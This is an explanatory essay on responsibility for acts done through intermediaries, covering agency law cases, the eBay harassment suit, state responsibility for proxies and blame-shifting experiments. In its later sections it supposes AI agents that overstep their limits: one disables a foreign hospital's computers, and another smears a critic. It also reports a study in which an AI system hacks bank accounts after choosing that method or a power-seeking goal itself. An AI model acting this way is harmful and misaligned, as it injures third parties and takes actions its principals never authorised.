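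Sometimes the principal's identity matters so much that the agent's silence about it is enough to prevent a contract between the principal and the other party. In *Said v Butt* (1920), a theatre had twice refused to sell Said a ticket for a first night, so he had someone else buy one without mentioning him. The theatre turned him away at the door, and he sued its managing director. Mr Justice McCardie held that Said had no contract with the theatre, because on such an occasion the management chose its audience personally.

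Courts have not extended this to ordinary sales of land. In *Dyster v Randall* (1926), Dyster knew that Randall would never sell to him, so he bought through an agent who did not reveal whom he was acting for. The court enforced the sale because the buyer's identity did not matter to that contract. In *Nash v Dix* (1898), the owners of a Congregational chapel rejected an approach from a Roman Catholic committee, then sold to a man who had arranged to resell the building to the committee for £100 more than he paid. He could enforce the sale because he was buying on his own account and was not the committee's agent, even though the building was to go to the committee the owners had rejected.

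An intermediary can also lie by blaming a principal who was not involved. In *Hersom v Bernett* (1954), a seller of stolen goods claimed he had acted only as an agent. The judge rejected his account of who the principal was and held him personally liable.

A principal may ratify an unauthorised act by approving it afterwards. The act then binds the principal as if the agent had been authorised from the start. DeMott points out in *Ratification* that this gives the principal a free option. While the third party waits, the principal can watch the market, then adopt the deal if prices have moved in its favour and reject it if they have not.

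English law does not let an undisclosed principal ratify a contract. In *Keighley, Maxsted and Co v Durant* (1901), Roberts, a corn merchant, had authority to buy wheat for himself and another firm up to a set price. He agreed to buy from Durant at a higher price in his own name, privately intending the purchase for both. The firm approved the purchase the next day, but nobody took delivery, and Durant sued the firm. The House of Lords rejected his claim because Roberts had not told Durant that he was acting for anyone else, according to Chest of Books' *Story Case*. Lord Shand contrasted an agency that exists when the contract is made, which evidence can prove, with "an intention locked up in the mind of the contractor".

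The rule prevents a stranger from stepping into a contract after it is made, but in this case it protected the hidden firm at the seller's expense. It is also hard to reconcile with *Watteau*, because the brewers had to pay for cigars they had forbidden, while Keighley, Maxsted did not have to pay for wheat it had approved. One possible explanation is that Humble was running the brewers' own business, whereas Roberts was a merchant in his own right.

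### A principal that does not exist

People often sign contracts for a company before registering it. In *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), three promoters bought wine "on behalf of" a hotel company they had not yet formed. Once formed, the company adopted the contract, used the wine and collapsed without paying. The court held the promoters personally liable because the company could not ratify a contract made before it existed, and the contract would have had no effect unless it bound the people who signed it.

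DeMott's description of an agent as an extension of the principal helps explain the result. If there is no principal, the agent has nobody's legal position to extend. But someone still received the wine, and only the people who signed knew, or could easily have found out, that the company did not exist. Section 6.04 of the Restatement follows this reasoning. Anyone who contracts for a supposed principal becomes a party to the contract if he knows or has reason to know that the principal does not exist or lacks the capacity to contract, unless the third party agrees otherwise. Britain's Companies Act 2006 similarly makes those who act for an unformed company personally liable by default. A seller who knowingly agrees to hold only the future company liable takes the risk that it will never be formed.

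An intermediary who honestly believes he has authority may still be liable if he does not. English courts treat anyone who claims to have authority as promising that he has it. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors kept defending a lawsuit without knowing that their client had become insane, which had ended their authority. The Court of Appeal made them pay the other side's costs.

American and English law differ on whether a principal can ratify an act done while it lacked capacity. In the United States, DeMott writes, the principal must have existed when the agent acted but needs capacity only when it ratifies. English law requires capacity at both times. She thinks the stricter rule is unwarranted for individuals, because she sees no reason to let a third party who made a bargain with a minor's agent back out when the minor comes of age and wants to keep it.

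### Liability for wrongs

Contract rules help people who chose to deal with the intermediary. The company's critic did not choose to, so she must rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as defamation and negligence. An employer is vicariously liable (liable for a wrong someone else committed) for torts that an employee commits within the scope of employment. The employee is also liable.

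For the American Law Institute, an employee acts within the scope of employment when doing assigned work or something else subject to the employer's control. An act is outside that scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A driver who speeds to finish his deliveries is acting within the scope of his job, but one who uses the van at the weekend to burgle a house is not. The employer need not have ordered the wrong or known about it to be liable. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, justifies this strictness on the ground that principals should not escape the consequences of their choices by using agents.

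For this purpose, an employee is an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how he does the work. Someone who promises a result and decides how to achieve it, as a roofer usually does, is an independent contractor, and his client is ordinarily not liable for his torts. The usual justification is that the contractor is better placed to prevent accidents and insure against them. That justification is less convincing when the contractor has neither assets nor insurance, and a client who expects trouble has a reason to choose such a contractor.

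Courts recognise several exceptions. A client is liable for a tort that it authorised or later ratified, and for its own carelessness if it hires someone it should have known was unfit. The client also keeps some duties no matter who does the work, commonly those that come with unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. It may also be vicariously liable when an agent commits a tort while dealing with others under the client's apparent authority, as a salesman might who defrauds customers in its name. That last exception rarely helps against a hidden principal, because people who read a smear under an invented name don't think the author speaks for the client.

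### The employee who posts the smear

When the company's manager tells an employee that somebody ought to deal with the critic, and the employee posts lies about her, the company will probably have to pay. The employee was trying to protect the company's business and was carrying out something close to an assignment. Even if the manager had a polite letter in mind, that hardly affects the company's liability, because an employee can act wrongfully while doing an assigned job. The company's best argument is that the employee was pursuing his own grudge. That argument would be stronger if he worked in the warehouse and had never spoken to the manager about her. The manager is personally liable only if he took part in the wrong, for instance by directing it, so what he meant does matter to his own liability.

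The civil case against eBay raised the same issues. In her *Memorandum and Order* (2025), Judge Patti Saris set out the evidence in the light most favourable to the Steiners, as she had to at that stage. Baugh, the security chief, testified that Wendy Jones, the senior executive he reported to, had asked him to handle the couple "off the radar" and said she did not want to know the details. Steve Wymer, the communications chief, texted Baugh: "I want to see ashes. As long as it takes. Whatever it takes." Jones and Wymer, like Wenig, deny any part in the campaign.

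eBay blamed a few "rogue employees", according to Law360's *EBay Must Face Punitive Damages For Some Stalking Claims* (2024). The judge ruled that a jury would have to decide whether the company had ratified what its lower-level staff did, as *Lawsuit of Natick couple harassed by eBay can go to trial* (2025) reports. The settlement came first. eBay itself will pay $46 million of the couple's $48.7 million, and Jones and Wymer will contribute $550,000 between them, according to Law360's *EBay, Former Execs To Pay $55.7M Over Couple's Harassment* (2026).

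Veronica Zea, one of the seven people convicted, worked at eBay as an analyst but was formally employed by a security contractor. The team paid for the deliveries with a credit card the contractor had issued. Saris nevertheless dismissed every claim against the contractor. *Franchise Frontlines* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Buchalter, explains that Saris applied the borrowed-servant doctrine because eBay gave Zea her assignments, supervised her and evaluated her work, while the contractor handled only administration. On that reasoning, a company cannot avoid responsibility for a worker's actions merely by having another firm employ her.

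### The fixer

The consultant the company hires for "reputation work" is harder to link to it legally. He chooses his own methods and the company asks for no details, so he is probably an independent contractor. Approving his drafts and picking his targets would make him look more like an employee and create evidence that the company had authorised the posts. Loose direction makes an intermediary unreliable, but it also weakens the legal case against the principal.

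The critic's best argument is that the company authorised the smear. She can prove this without a written order if she has evidence that the consultant reasonably understood the company to want something of the kind. Such evidence could include a fee far too large for ordinary publicity or an earlier job that ended the same way. A court would hesitate to infer authorisation from the words "reputation work" alone, because a reasonable consultant would not assume that a client wants him to break the law. She could also argue that the company was careless in hiring him, if a routine check would have revealed his methods.

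Ratification is a weaker argument. Federal courts in the western United States require a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act with full knowledge of the events, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Ratification*. A company that asked no questions can say it never had that knowledge, unless a court treats its ignorance as wilful blindness.

The critic's case is also harder because the consultant passed the job on to a writer. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent may appoint a subagent only if he has actual or apparent authority to do so. *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a case in which a marketing firm sent an unlawful text message and the plaintiff sued five other companies for ratifying it. The court held that four of them could not have ratified the message because the firm was not their agent and had not claimed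 to be. A writer who posts under an invented name does not claim to act for anyone. Unless the critic can prove that he was the company's subagent, she may be left with claims against only him and the consultant, who may not have the money to pay her.

The company will find it much harder to deny that it authorised a second smear if it learns how the consultant silenced this critic, pays his bill and then hires him to deal with the next one. If a principal knew of similar acts in the past and did not object, that helps to show what the agent could reasonably think the principal wanted.

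## When a state answers for its proxies

Governments hire fixers too, and if a fixer harms people in another country, that country may try to hold the government responsible under international law. A state answers for its own officials even when they disobey orders, much as an employer answers for its employees. The victim usually has to prove much more when an outsider caused the harm, so a government that wants to stay hidden has a reason to use one.

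Courts and governments take most of the rules from the International Law Commission's 2001 *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. States have never turned its articles into a treaty, but those on attribution carry weight because, as Chen and colleagues explain, they largely record customary law, meaning rules that states already follow and regard as binding. A state is responsible only if an act is legally its own and breaches one of its obligations.

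### Officials, contractors and adopted acts

Article 4 covers a state's organs, such as its ministries, army and intelligence services. An outside body also counts as an organ if it depends completely on the state and has no freedom of action. Chen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an emergency team that includes a private cybersecurity company but works under full government authority.

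Article 5 covers people and companies that a state's law empowers to exercise public authority, such as an internet provider that must carry out surveillance. The state answers for what they do in that role, even if they exceed their powers, but not for their ordinary commercial business.

Article 8 covers a "person or group of persons" acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. If any rule makes a state responsible for hired hackers or armed groups, it is usually this one. An instruction need not be detailed, but the state is not responsible on this ground for what an intermediary does beyond it. Direction implies a continuing relationship in which the state guides the work without express orders. Courts have disagreed mostly about control.

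Under Article 11, a state can make a private act its own by acknowledging and adopting it afterwards. Merely approving of the act, or quietly benefiting from it, is not enough. In November 1979 militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice found no proof that the militants had acted for Iran when they broke in. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, then endorsed the occupation and declared that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former shah. From that point the court treated the hostages' detention as Iran's act.

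### Three judgments on control

Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984 over its support for the contras, the rebels whom Oliver North later helped to supply. In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice treated two groups of intermediaries differently. It attributed the mining of Nicaraguan harbours to the United States because people paid by the CIA had laid the mines on its instructions and under the supervision of American agents.

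The contras had more independence. The court found that the United States had financed, trained, armed and organised them, and Nicaragua accused them of killing, torturing and kidnapping civilians. The court held that even if the United States had played a decisive part in funding the contras, choosing their targets and planning their whole campaign, this would not by itself make it responsible for those abuses. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred, because the contras could have committed them without US control.

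The judges also did not accept that the contras were completely dependent on the United States, noting that the fighting had continued after Congress stopped military aid in October 1984. They did not have the evidence of North's secret supply effort, most of which came out only after the judgment, so the contras may have looked more independent than they were.

The United States still lost, because it had breached its own duty not to intervene in Nicaragua by arming and training the contras. It never paid compensation, and Nicaragua dropped the claim in 1991.

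Thirteen years later another court, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), rejected the test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb who had abused prisoners during the Bosnian war. The trial judges had acquitted him of "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, a category of war crime that applied only to conflicts between states, because they thought the Bosnian Serb army had stopped acting for the Yugoslav government in Belgrade.

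In *Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* (1999), the appeal judges convicted Tadić of those crimes. They reasoned, in a passage reprinted in IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, that an organised group has a chain of command and its members normally follow its rules. It was therefore enough for a state to have "overall control" of the group as a whole. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić*, this meant equipping and financing the group and also coordinating or helping to plan its military activity. Belgrade had done both, so nobody had to prove that it had ordered a particular crime. For individuals and disorganised groups, the judges still required specific instructions or later public approval.

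In February 2007, the International Court of Justice decided a genocide case that Bosnia had brought in 1993, during the war. The court had to decide, among other things, whether Serbia was responsible for the killing of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in July 1995. According to its *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the court kept the effective-control test. Serbia had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army, but the court found no proof that Serbia had ordered the massacre or controlled the operation. The evidence suggested that the army's main staff had decided on the killings.

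The court rejected the overall control test for two reasons. The ICTY tried individuals, so it had no need to settle when a state is responsible, and a test suited to classifying a war need not suit that question. The test would also make states answer for conduct that was not really theirs. Cassese (2007), who had sat on the *Tadić* appeal, disputed both points in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*. He insisted that the tribunal had meant its test to apply generally and had based it on state practice, and that the court should have examined that practice.

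### One village under both tests

Suppose State A backs a militia that is fighting the government of State B, and the militia's soldiers burn a village and kill its people. Whether State A is responsible for the attack depends on what else it did besides backing the militia.

| State A's part | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| It supplies money and weapons | Not A's act | Not A's act |
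| It also helps to plan the campaign, but has no part in the raid on the village | Not A's act | A's act |
| Its officers also direct the raid from start to finish | A's act | A's act |
| It funds loose bands with no common command and helps them plan | Not A's act | Not A's act |

Supplying money and weapons is not enough to make a state responsible under either test, because a donor who can stop paying has influence over the militia but may have had no say in where it went or whom it killed. The tests give different results when State A helps run the war but leaves the raid to local commanders. A sponsor that wants to stay hidden would choose that arrangement anyway, since orders for particular raids leave evidence.

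The main complaint against the effective control test is that a government can pay for an army, help to set its aims and still avoid legal responsibility by staying away from the worst operations. In a dissent published by the International Court of Justice (2007), the court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, argued that the strict test was unsuitable where a state and an armed group share a criminal purpose. For example, if both want to drive out a population, the group hardly needs orders for each village.

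The case for the strict test rests partly on the consequences of attribution. An injured state may take countermeasures against the state responsible, and if the wrong was an armed attack, it may use force in self-defence. A looser test would therefore let it lawfully retaliate against more states. It could also make a sponsor responsible for abuses it had tried to prevent by taking part in the planning.

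Defenders can add that a sponsor remains liable for its own conduct, as the United States was for arming the contras. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) reports that Serbia violated the convention by failing to prevent the genocide. But Bosnia received no money because it could not show that Serbian pressure would have stopped the killing. Liability for a sponsor's own conduct may therefore be worth much less to the victims than liability for the massacre itself.

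### Hackers at three distances

Tim Maurer, a cyber policy researcher, distinguishes three relations between states and hackers in *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018). Under delegation, the state controls hackers closely, as it might a contractor. Under orchestration, it gives money, tools or other support to hackers who share its aims and leaves them to choose how to act. Under sanctioning, by which Maurer means toleration, the state knows what the hackers are doing and lets them continue.

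Delegation can satisfy Article 8, or Article 5 if a law gives the contractor public authority. Chen and colleagues describe a state that secretly hires a software company to put malicious code into a widely used program, oversees production and makes sure that the program reaches its targets, which would be effective control. Orchestration usually would not amount to effective control, and Chen and colleagues list funding, tools and encouragement among the things that fall short. Tolerating hackers or giving them safe haven does not make their acts the state's own either.

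The overall control test would change fewer of these results than its supporters might hope. The ICTY devised it for organised armed groups, but many hacker collectives have no commander and little structure. Some scholars expect it to become a special rule for cyber operations, but Chen and colleagues think it is too early to say that it has. Chatham House (2026) sees important limits on international law's ability to constrain and punish cyber proxies.

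### Accusation and proof

Governments often accuse others of cyberattacks in phrases such as "highly likely" or "almost certain". These phrases express an intelligence service's confidence, which no court has tested. In litigation, the accusing state must prove who acted and how that person was connected to the accused state. Tracing an operation to government computers may not prove that the state was responsible, since an outsider could have hijacked them. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study by international lawyers, calls this "usually insufficient evidence", according to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026).

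International courts have no single standard of proof. Chen and colleagues describe a range from evidence that supports a claim unless rebutted, through a balance of probabilities and clear and convincing evidence, to proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the Srebrenica case, the court required "fully conclusive" evidence because the charge was so grave. A victim can struggle to meet that standard when the accused state holds the documents. Serbia had produced defence council papers with passages blacked out, and the majority did not order it to hand over the full text. Judge Al-Khasawneh thought the court should at least have drawn inferences more freely.

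Chen and colleagues find no basis in current law for requiring a state whose infrastructure was used to launch a cyberattack to prove its innocence, as some writers propose. The group's Chinese and European members disagree about what a government must prove before it retaliates without going to court. The Chinese members want some minimum standard of evidence. The Europeans say that international law prescribes none, but that a government that retaliates against the wrong state may itself have acted unlawfully.

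They also disagree about evidence that a government obtains by breaking the law, for example by hacking into the suspect's networks. The Europeans would let such evidence support an accusation, though they would still hold the state responsible for the hacking, while the Chinese members would not let it be used. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice condemned Britain for sweeping Albanian waters for mines without permission, but still relied on evidence from the sweep.

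### Harm from a state's own territory

Albania lost that case without anyone proving who laid the mines, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of foreign states. This duty requires due diligence, which means that a state must take reasonable steps once it knows of the danger, but need not guarantee that no harm will occur. The duty can apply to Maurer's third relation, in which a government leaves hackers alone. The victim must show what the government knew and could have done, but does not have to prove that it gave orders.

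Governments disagree about how far the duty of due diligence extends online. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on designing AI agents to obey treaties, quotes the legal scholar Talita Dias as finding that most states that have taken a position apply the duty to harm online as well as offline. Britain said in 2021 that it did not yet see enough state practice to establish a specific rule for cyberspace. The European members of Chen's group think that a state must at least stop an ongoing wrongful operation that comes from or passes through its infrastructure.

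### An AI agent run by a state

Suppose a military cyber command deploys an AI agent to defend its networks. The agent mistakes a foreign hospital's computers for the source of an attack and disables them. No officer chose the hospital as a target or knew that the agent had done so.

If the AI agent is a tool, its operation is part of the cyber command's conduct, and Article 4 makes that the state's conduct. Effective control would not be at issue, just as it would not be for an army's missile that flew off course. If the AI agent were a "person" under Article 8, the hospital's government would have to prove that the state had instructed or controlled the particular operation. A state could then reduce its responsibility by giving the AI agent a vague goal and leaving it alone. The complaint about arm's-length support would also apply to software, even though the state had chosen it, switched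 it on and could switch it off.

The tool view also fits the existing law better. Some scholars would read "organ" or "entity" in the articles to include AI systems with delegated state authority. One objection, published on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2024), is that the articles are about human beings and that this reading describes what the law might become. *Treaty-Following AI* considers giving AI agents legal personality in domestic law and making them organs, which would make the state responsible for their actions even when they exceeded their instructions. It advises against giving them personality in international law, because that would separate them from the states that deploy them.

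Several writers nonetheless see a gap in the law. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that AI-initiated state cyber operations escape accountability because rules for online platforms exclude states and the law of war assumes human operators. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that attribution depends on identifiable human intent, which may be missing when automated defences block or reroute traffic across a border. But the Commission's rules on attribution do not generally require intent, so an officer's act is the state's act whether he meant the harm or caused it by mistake.

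Intent and foresight matter more when a court asks whether the state broke an obligation. Genocide requires intent to destroy a group, and a breach of due diligence requires a failure to take reasonable care. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) gives weight to whether an AI-enabled operation caused the harm and whether the harm was foreseeable. The hospital's government could therefore prove that the shutdown was the other state's act and still lose if the rule it relied on required knowledge that nobody had.

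Lawyers and technical specialists at a workshop in November 2025 also doubted that AI required new rules in the law of armed conflict. They concluded that AI makes cyber operations larger and harder to detect but does not fundamentally change them, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026). Some participants thought that faster or less predictable systems might change that conclusion.

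Proof remains difficult even if the legal classification is simple. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* proposes separate findings on whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. The second finding relies on a documented authorisation that identifies the responsible unit or commander. Such a record would answer the hospital's question, but the accused state would normally hold it and have little reason to release it.

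A state is harder to hold responsible when it has a contractor run the AI agent. Unless the contractor has public authority under Article 5, it becomes the "person or group" under Article 8 and the AI agent is its tool. The victim must then prove that the state instructed the contractor or controlled the operation. If the state asked only for surveillance and the AI agent also destroyed data, the destruction may not be the state's act. The same analysis applies when hackers use a commercial AI model, as in the espionage campaign that the American company Anthropic reported in November 2025. The state's responsibility depends on its relationship to the hackers, regardless of which country the model comes from.

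A duty of due diligence might still apply to the state from which the contractor works. According to an article in Just Security, an American law and policy forum, states must take care when they allow people to develop or deploy AI agents on their territory, and this duty covers malfunctions as well as misuse. The argument is unsettled, and a government that had never heard of the AI agent could say it had no reason to act.

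## Whether an intermediary reduces blame: the experiments

Courts use rules to attribute an act to someone, but customers, colleagues and voters mostly rely on their own sense of who was to blame, and jurors bring theirs to court. Since the late 2000s, economists and psychologists have run experiments to test whether people blame a principal less when someone else carries out the harmful act. Participants who judge the principal usually know that he delegated the task and what happened next. If they still blame him less, concealment cannot be the reason, and a principal who is also hard to trace benefits from both the delegation and the concealment.

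### Twenty points and a delegate

Much of this research builds on a game in Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), run with students in Zurich. In each group of four, one player decided how to split 20 points, each worth 3 Swiss francs (then about $2.40). Economists call this player the dictator because the others have no veto. He could give everyone 5 points, or take 9, give 9 to a second player and leave 1 for each of the two receivers. In most versions he could also let the second player, the delegate, choose between these splits. The delegate could not refuse, and earned as much as the dictator under either split.

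In the versions with punishment, the computer picked one receiver, who could spend one point to take up to seven points in total from the other players. Receivers committed in advance to a punishment for every possible situation. Each of the 920 students took part in one version.

| Version | Could the dictator delegate? | Could receivers punish? | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither option | No | No | 136 |
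| Punishment only | No | Yes | 128 |
| Delegation only | Yes | No | 140 |
| Main version | Yes | Yes | 144 |
| Die | Only to a die | Yes | 132 |
| No direct unfair choice | Yes | Yes | 144 |
| Ten rounds | Yes | Yes | 96 |

In the main version, receivers took these amounts on average:

| What happened | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
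| The dictator delegated and the delegate chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The dictator delegated and the delegate chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| The dictator chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 |

A dictator who delegated avoided more than two-thirds of the punishment for an unfair split, although he profited just as much. Dictators seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when receivers could punish and only 17% did when receivers could not.

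Delegating was also the most profitable choice. Two in five delegates chose the unfair split, so a dictator who delegated could expect 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points, compared with 4.73 for choosing the unfair split himself and 4.80 for choosing the fair one. The option to delegate mainly changed who took the blame, and receivers fared about the same with or without it. When they could punish, 38% of groups ended with the unfair split if the dictator had to decide for himself, and 39% if he could delegate.

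In another version, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew would produce the unfair split 40% of the time. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from him, compared with 4.64 when he chose that split himself. Delegating still reduced his punishment by about a third, even though the receivers had nobody else to hold responsible.

Bartling and Fischbacher also tried a version in which the dictator could not choose the unfair split himself, so he could get 9 points only by delegating. When the delegate chose the unfair split, receivers took only 1.53 points from the dictator, not significantly more than in the main version, even though his motive for delegating should have been easier to guess.

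Repetition did not weaken the effect. Over ten rounds with changing groups, receivers took 3.43 points from dictators who acted unfairly themselves and 0.86 from those whose delegates acted unfairly, with no trend over time. The share of dictators who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

### A formula for responsibility

Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people hold a player responsible for an outcome to the extent that his move made it more likely. Let *a* be the share of dictators who choose the unfair split themselves, *d* the share who delegate, and *b* the share of delegates who choose the unfair split. Before anyone moves, the chance of an unfair split is

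p = a + (d × b).

Delegating changes that chance from p to b, and an unfair choice by the delegate then raises it from b to 1. If b is greater than p, their shares of the responsibility are

dictator: (b − p) / (1 − p)

delegate: (1 − b) / (1 − p).

If b is no greater than p, delegating did not make the unfair split more likely, and the delegate bears all the responsibility.

The percentages for the main version imply that 6 of the 36 dictators chose the unfair split, 20 delegated, and 8 of the 20 delegates chose it too. So b is 0.4 and p is about 0.167 + 0.222 = 0.389. The dictator's share is (0.4 − 0.389) / (1 − 0.389), or about 2%, and the delegate's is 98%. The dictator's share is so small because delegating raised the receivers' chance of an unfair split only from 39% to 40%.

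The result depends heavily on how people expect delegates to behave. If 80% of delegates had been unfair, with all else unchanged, p would have been 0.611 and the dictator's share of responsibility about 49%. By this measure, a client who hires a fixer from a trade known for acting unfairly keeps about half the responsibility.

The measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for a model in which receivers object only to unequal outcomes and 29% for one based on players' intentions. But it underpredicts how much receivers punish dictators who delegate. In the main version, when the delegate was unfair, the measure predicted that these dictators would receive 2% of the punishment, but they received about a quarter. Bartling and Fischbacher point out that such a dictator could have guaranteed a fair split but did not.

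With longer chains, people may pay even less attention to whoever started them. In *Blame and Praise* (Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues, 2022), five voters decided one after another, by majority, how to divide 50 points with five recipients. Recipients punished the third unfair voter most, because that vote decided the outcome. On average they did not punish the first unfair voter more than the others, though a small group did focus on the first. The voters were equals who had not hired one another, so the result is only a loose guide to how people would judge a client who hires a consultancy that hires an investigator.

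### Intermediaries with little choice

Recipients may have punished the Zurich delegates so heavily because the delegates could have been fair. Oexl and Grossman (2013) removed the fair option by giving the intermediary a choice between two unfair splits. Recipients still punished him more than when the dictator had picked an unfair split directly, and they punished the dictator less. The intermediary avoided the extra blame when he could only start a random draw. *Receiving Credit* (Argenton, Potters and Yang, 2022) lists the experiment among several in which delegation diverted punishment from the principal.

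In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011), Coffman tested whether using an intermediary reduces a dictator's punishment even when nobody can punish the intermediary instead. A dictator could share $10 with a recipient directly. He could instead take up to $10 from an intermediary, who then divided another $10 with the recipient and had to keep at least as much as the dictator had taken. If the dictator took all $10, the recipient got nothing. An onlooker who saw every move could punish only the dictator, but punished him less for taking $10 from the intermediary than for keeping the whole $10 directly.

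*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) found that delegation left recipients with less. According to *Do I care if others lie?* (Kandul and Kirchkamp, 2016), many principals in that experiment handed the decision to intermediaries, who served the principals' interests better than the principals themselves did, even without a direct incentive. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that the principals tended to choose the intermediaries who would give least. The Zurich dictators could not choose their delegates, which may explain why their receivers did no worse.

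Kandul and Kirchkamp found that some people similarly prefer to have someone else lie for them. In their game, 31% of senders delegated the message when misleading the receiver would earn them more, compared with 10% when the truth paid just as well. When lying paid more, 47% of senders who would have told the truth themselves delegated, compared with 27% of those who would have lied. An intermediary may therefore be more useful to a manager who is unwilling to lie than to one who would lie personally.

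Whether an intermediary reduces blame can depend on whether people judge the cases separately or together. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009), Paharia and colleagues asked people to judge a drug company that either raised the price of a medicine itself or sold the rights to a smaller firm that raised it further. People who read only one version were more lenient towards the company when it had sold the rights. This difference disappeared when people saw both versions side by side.

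The Zurich results make it doubtful that comparison always has this effect. Each receiver set punishments for both direct and delegated unfairness, and still punished dictators more lightly when they delegated. This may be because the Zurich delegate really did decide, whereas the company that sold the rights could easily predict what the buyer would do.

A principal who delegates also gives up some credit for a fair outcome. Argenton and colleagues ran the Zurich game online with American students, who could reward players instead of punishing them. Dictators earned larger rewards when they chose the fair split themselves than when a delegate chose it for them. A separate version with punishment reproduced the Zurich pattern.

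### Machines as intermediaries

Software can seem to choose, as the Zurich delegates did, but like the die it has no money to take away. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested how people treat those who delegate to software. The 149 participants, at a German university, solved logic puzzles. Each then decided whether another participant's pay would depend on their own answers or a delegate's. The delegate was another person for about half of them and, for the rest, an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the people in the room. The participants whose pay was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's earnings by up to 40 units, with 10 units worth a euro.

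Decision-makers usually received something even after a wrong answer. Those who could delegate to an algorithm received 12.96 units if the algorithm had made the mistake and 8.53 if they had made it themselves, a statistically significant difference. Those who could delegate to a person received 8.26 units if that person had made the mistake and 7.29 if they had made it themselves, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people to evade punishment. But a significant gain with a machine and a non-significant one with a person do not establish that the two gains differ, and the paper reports no direct test. People were also not significantly more likely to delegate to the algorithm (56%) than to a person (46%).

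Delegating to a person brought no clear benefit in this experiment, unlike in Zurich. This may be because it is hard to shift blame onto someone who was trying to help. The human helper only got a puzzle wrong, whereas the Zurich delegate chose to enrich himself and the dictator at the receivers' expense.

Earlier work by Gogoll and Uhl, two members of the same team, found the opposite preference. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) describes their experiment, in which impartial observers could reward or punish people who had delegated a decision affecting someone else. Observers were more generous to those who had delegated to a person than to those who had used a computer, whatever the outcome.

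Kirchkamp and Strobel's 399-person experiment asked decision-makers how responsible and guilty they felt, so it doesn't show how outsiders would judge them. When two partners shared a decision, the selfish option took effect only if both chose it. People felt less responsible for the outcome when they shared the decision with another person than when they decided alone. Replacing the human partner with a computer made no clear difference to that feeling or to their guilt. The abstract of Strobel and Kirchkamp's 2017 conference version had reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one of these experiments.

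More recent results also differ, depending partly on what people are asked. In *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, Hüholt (2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 participants and real donations. Delegating lowered perceived responsibility, and it did so more when the delegate was an AI system than a person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people took advice but made the decision themselves. Evaluators considered selfish decision-makers more responsible if they had followed advice from AI rather than from a person, but when punishing cost the evaluators money, they punished both groups equally. Responsibility ratings may therefore be a poor guide to how people will punish.

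### Ordering the crime or setting the goal

The experiment closest to the case of the company that tells an AI agent to "reduce criticism" is in Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). About 160 people in Britain and the United States each read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one, the user orders it to make money by hacking. In another, the user asks it only to make money, and it decides to hack. In the third, it adopts the goal of gaining power, decides that money would help and then hacks. Participants rated how much each party was to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

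| Who decided what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user set the goal and ordered the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user set the goal, and the AI system chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI system chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Leaving the method to the AI system cut the user's blame by 37 points. A user who had asked for money received about as much blame as one whose system had set its own goal. A principal who expects the software to do something improper therefore has a reason to give it a vague goal. Principals cheat more when they can set goals instead of explicit rules, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*.

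This protection from blame probably depends on the user seeming innocent. Readers rated the user's ability to foresee the harm at 81 when he ordered the hacking and 42 when he only asked for money. The story described an ordinary user with a harmless aim, and Carro and Lagnado did not test a user who knew that the system had hacked banks before. A company that gives the same two-word goal after its AI agent has smeared one critic might get less sympathy.

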